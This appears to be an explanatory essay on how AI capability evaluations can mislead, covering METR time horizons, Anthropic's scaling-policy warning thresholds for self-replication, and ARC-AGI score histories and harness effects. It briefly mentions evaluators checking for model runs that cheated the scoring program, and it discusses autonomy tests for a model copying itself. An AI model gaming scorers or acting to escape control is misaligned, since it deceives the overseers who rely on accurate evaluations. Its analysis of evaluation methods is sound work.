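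METR's November update added much longer tasks. These are expensive to time, and some have no successful human attempt. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed METR's earlier data to test how errors in the human completion times affect the results. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any particular horizon estimate.

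Equal proportional increases in task length may not represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

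Some important work also has no answer that a program can check. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, so a count of successes would be zero. But METR also graded quality, and newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Graded judgements can reveal progress that a pass-or-fail score would miss, but they depend on the judges' standards, and METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

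### A safety margin in company policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 treated an overall success rate of 50% on a set of autonomy tasks as an early sign that a model could copy itself and survive without human help. A model that reached this score would need stronger safeguards. Anthropic also committed to testing for such signs after every fourfold increase in effective computation, which includes better training methods as well as more hardware. It aimed to set the warning level low enough that a model that reached it would still need about six times more effective computation to become dangerous.

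Anthropic has since revised the policy. Under the original, testing at every fourfold increase left a developer some room within the sixfold margin, provided the ability did not jump between tests. But GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 0.9% to 8.4% when the number of parameters doubled. Snell and colleagues forecast thresholds from models that were still failing, but their forecasts extended only to models with about two to four times as much training computation, less than the margin Anthropic wanted.

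A policy based only on the average success rate would not distinguish a model that always solves the same half of the tasks from one that solves every task half the time. The second model is more worrying if someone can rerun it until it succeeds.

### False alarms from easy steps

Early steps are often the easiest, so a model can complete many of them without being close to finishing. The two invented models in the table have the same success rate on a four-step task. The last column shows what happens if further training doubles the odds of success at each step.

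| Success rate at each step | Average steps completed | Whole task now | Whole task after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 30%, 30%, 30% | 0.4 | 0.8% | 4.5% |
| 100%, 100%, 100%, 0.8% | 3.0 | 0.8% | 1.6% |

The model in the first row improves much faster than the model in the second, because small gains at four steps multiply. An evaluator who looked only at the average number of steps completed would worry more about the second model. Testing each step separately, as in the milestone method, reveals the difference.

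Success on tidy test problems can also overstate what a model can do in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections of METR's time horizon at 80% reliability with data from inside AI companies. The projections were 33 times longer than the horizon in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times longer than in Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because the projections came partly from scores on other benchmarks. METR cautions that its tasks are cleaner and better specified than most jobs, and that models do worse on messier tasks.

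### False comfort from weak testing

A model can also look safer than it is if evaluators give it too little help or time. When AISI measured cyber horizons, it limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare results over the years. GPT-5.5 failed some attempts at one of the six longest tasks under this limit, but solved it every time without the limit. AISI acknowledges that results under the limit understate what models can do. They are useful for following a trend, but policymakers who treated them as the most a model could do would introduce safeguards too late.

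Trouble with tools can also hide an ability, as Yu and colleagues found when they restarted coding agents from a partial run. To reduce such errors, METR chooses and adjusts the software that runs each model on a separate set of practice tasks. It then checks whether the model had enough tokens in the main test. Human reviewers also look for runs where the model cheated the scoring program, since those would raise the horizon without real success.

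Even good tests of one version of a model may not show what the next version can do. AISI had already tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview before a later one became the first to complete Cooling Tower, so a developer who tested only at each new release could have missed the change.

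## ARC-AGI: near-zero scores that did not last

ARC-AGI is a series of three tests built from puzzles that people can solve without special training. Language models started near zero on every version, and the best later came close to a perfect score, so the series provides three cases for checking what a near-zero score meant.

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

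The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, produces two kinds of score. One comes from its own tests of AI companies' models on a semi-private set of puzzles. The other comes from competitions in which teams submit programs that run offline on limited hardware. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the competition's cost limit as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. Companies' models often cost far more per puzzle, so the two kinds of score are not comparable.

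### Four years near zero

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI in 2020, GPT-4 scored close to 0%, and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet explained these results by arguing that a language model stores millions of small programs learned from human text and retrieves the one that fits the prompt. In his view, it fails on new puzzles because it cannot combine those programs into a new one, and making it bigger only gives it more programs to retrieve.

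Other kinds of software did much better. The program that won a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations, and Chollet put the limit of such brute-force methods at around 50%. Solving some puzzles this way was not a sign that the programs were learning to reason.

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle, at about $26 per puzzle. With 1,024 samples and 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%, at about $4,560 per puzzle. The extra sampling added only about 12 points to a score already far above GPT-4o's.

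Chollet's claim about scale has held up fairly well. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the newest base models still did poorly on the first version of ARC-AGI in March 2026. But o3, a system built on a language model, succeeded, so the low scores did not reveal a lasting limit of such systems. Chollet took its success to prove that "architecture is everything", while admitting that outsiders could only speculate about how it worked.

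Practice on similar puzzles may also have raised o3's score. OpenAI had trained the tested version on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. It is therefore unclear how much of the jump came from learning to reason and how much from learning this type of puzzle.

### The second version and synthetic puzzles

The second version, launched in March 2025, kept the grids but used rules with more steps. People needed about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version. Chollet had predicted from early tests that o3 might score below 30% even with heavy computation. The best systems initially scored only in the low single digits, according to IntuitionLabs.

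By the end of the year, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 45% at $77.16 per puzzle. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that a system from the AI lab Poetiq had a verified score of 54% at $30.57. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 89.2% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November.

Competition entries started lower and rose almost as far. The 2025 winners, a team from NVIDIA, scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize. They used a model with 4 billion parameters, synthetic puzzles and test-time training, which briefly trains the model during the test. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and four teams passed the 85% target.

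One 2026 entry shows how many things had changed in a year. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard. The system fit an open model with 176 billion parameters onto four small graphics cards. Several copies of the model wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another step revised their answers. Frieder attributes the result to the combination rather than to any single part.

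Scores could also improve without a bigger model. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. The previous year's winner scored lower with a model about 50 times larger, although the two scores come from different sets of puzzles.

The Foundation suspects that AI companies' models also benefited from synthetic puzzles. A company can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. The Foundation points to Gemini 3 Deep Think, which correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours ("Green (3)") even though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material in training, but it doesn't show how much that raised its score.

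### Games without instructions

The third version, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games that have no instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid, takes one action at a time, and must work out the rules and the goal. The Foundation made the private games unlike the public ones so that practice on public examples would help less.

The score depends on how few actions the model takes. For each completed level,

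level score = min(1.15, human actions / model's actions)²

where "human actions" is roughly the median among people who finished that level. Later levels count for more: in a five-level game, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. The Foundation also stops a model that has used five times as many actions as a typical person.

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. A model can score this low and still complete some levels. If every game had five levels, a model could score 0.5% by finishing the first level of every game with about 3.7 times as many actions as a person. It could get the same score by earning just over a quarter of the points in one of the 55 semi-private games and none in the others. The first result would show a weak but general ability to get started, while the second would show that the model had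 understood one game.

The gap between models and people was also smaller than it looked. The Foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of about ten testers finished each one. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders estimate that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

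### The same model with and without its memory

A harness is the software that shows a model each frame of the game and passes its actions back. OpenAI found two problems with the harness that the Foundation used to test GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model kept having to work out the game again. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

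OpenAI changed two settings so that the model's reasoning was kept and old material was summarised instead of deleted, which is called compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. Neither setting gave the model any information about the games, so the original score understated what it could do. But the model still scored below OpenAI's estimate for an average person, even on the easier public games.

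The Foundation then began testing models both ways. Its "provider adapter" lets a model use its own company's tools for managing memory, while the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. These are GPT-6 Astra's semi-private scores from September 2026, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
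|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At low effort, the same model scored 17.5% or 98.0% depending on the software around it. The adapter also cut the cost of the maximum-effort run from $26,098 to $17,332.

With the standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with low reasoning. This may be because, without private reasoning, the model writes more of its thinking in the visible notes, which the harness keeps. The bottom row also suggests that the adapter helped in ways other than saving reasoning, since a model that does no private reasoning has little to save.

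The adapter explains only part of the rise in scores. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which The Next Web had also made, because Sol's score came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement in two months. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% with an adapter. Faisal gives its standard score as 70.3% and reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest standard score, 81.2%.

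The evidence is mixed on whether the setup explains why some models scored under 1% at launch. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that let a model use code to search its record of the game. On a variant of one public game, TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without this harness and 97.1% with it, so the zero came from the setup. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% both with and without the harness.

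The Foundation concluded that specially built harnesses do not carry over to unfamiliar games. However, the TR87 example suggests some carry-over, because the Foundation says the researchers had built their harnesses for three other games.

### How much warning the first successes gave

The table covers AI companies' models only and treats 85%, the competition's target, as saturation.

| Version | Launch | Time below 5% | Time from 5% to 85% |
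|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2019 | About four years from GPT-3's zero | Less than a year |
| Second | March 2025 | At most eight months | At most 15 months |
| Third | March 2026 | Just over three months | Eight weeks with the adapter; not yet reached without it |

A score of 5% was a sign of rapid progress on all three versions, but most developers would need more warning to prepare for a dangerous ability. On the third version, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% on 9 July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% with the adapter at the start of September.

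Scores below 1% did not help predict the large improvement that soon followed. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, and its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 0.18% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Extrapolating from those two scores would have predicted a further decline, but Opus 5 scored 30%.

Scores on the previous version did not reliably predict scores on the next one either. Sol scored slightly higher than Opus 5 on the second version (92.5% against 90.4%), but its score on the third was only about a quarter of Opus 5's.

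The scores may have jumped partly because models either understood a game or did not. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understood the rules, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, although the Foundation had expected models to need far more actions even in games they could finish. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. An average of 30% could therefore be mostly a mix of games that a model plays well and games that it barely starts.

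Other abilities may not improve this quickly. ARC-AGI attracted large prizes and a lot of attention, and ARC Prize (2024) reported that at least seven well-funded startups had changed their priorities to work on it. Progress was also uneven. In October 2026, Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 57.5% on the second version but only 0.42% on the third.

### What Chollet and the critics conclude

Chollet thinks the first two versions detected a real change, from models that retrieve what they have learned to models that can adapt while they work. But the Foundation argued in March 2026 that this new ability was still tied to subjects that a model knew well and in which it could check its answers exactly. Astra's results weaken the claim about familiar subjects, since the private games were designed to be unfamiliar. They do not test the claim about exact checking, because every game has fixed rules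 and a definite way to win.

OpenAI objects that the low scores partly measured the Foundation's choice of software, and Chollet largely accepted this. The Decoder reports that he considers general-purpose settings fair if they are available to every customer and the tester reports them along with the cost. The Foundation still publishes standard scores because it wants to compare companies under the same conditions and believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should manage without the adapter. That is a reasonable demand of an AGI, but the standard score is a poor measure of what a model can do today, because the model loses its unstated reasoning after each move.

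The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, called Astra impressive. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) argues that the key unknown is how robustly it can model unfamiliar situations, and he expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. He also complains that outsiders know little about how the system works. Without that knowledge, they cannot rule out that OpenAI trained it on many similar games.

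The Foundation does not call Astra an AGI either. Chollet's test for AGI, from 2024, is whether anyone can still create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The Foundation plans to try to create such tasks again in early 2027 with a fourth version, which Faisal says will require new ideas rather than applying known ones.
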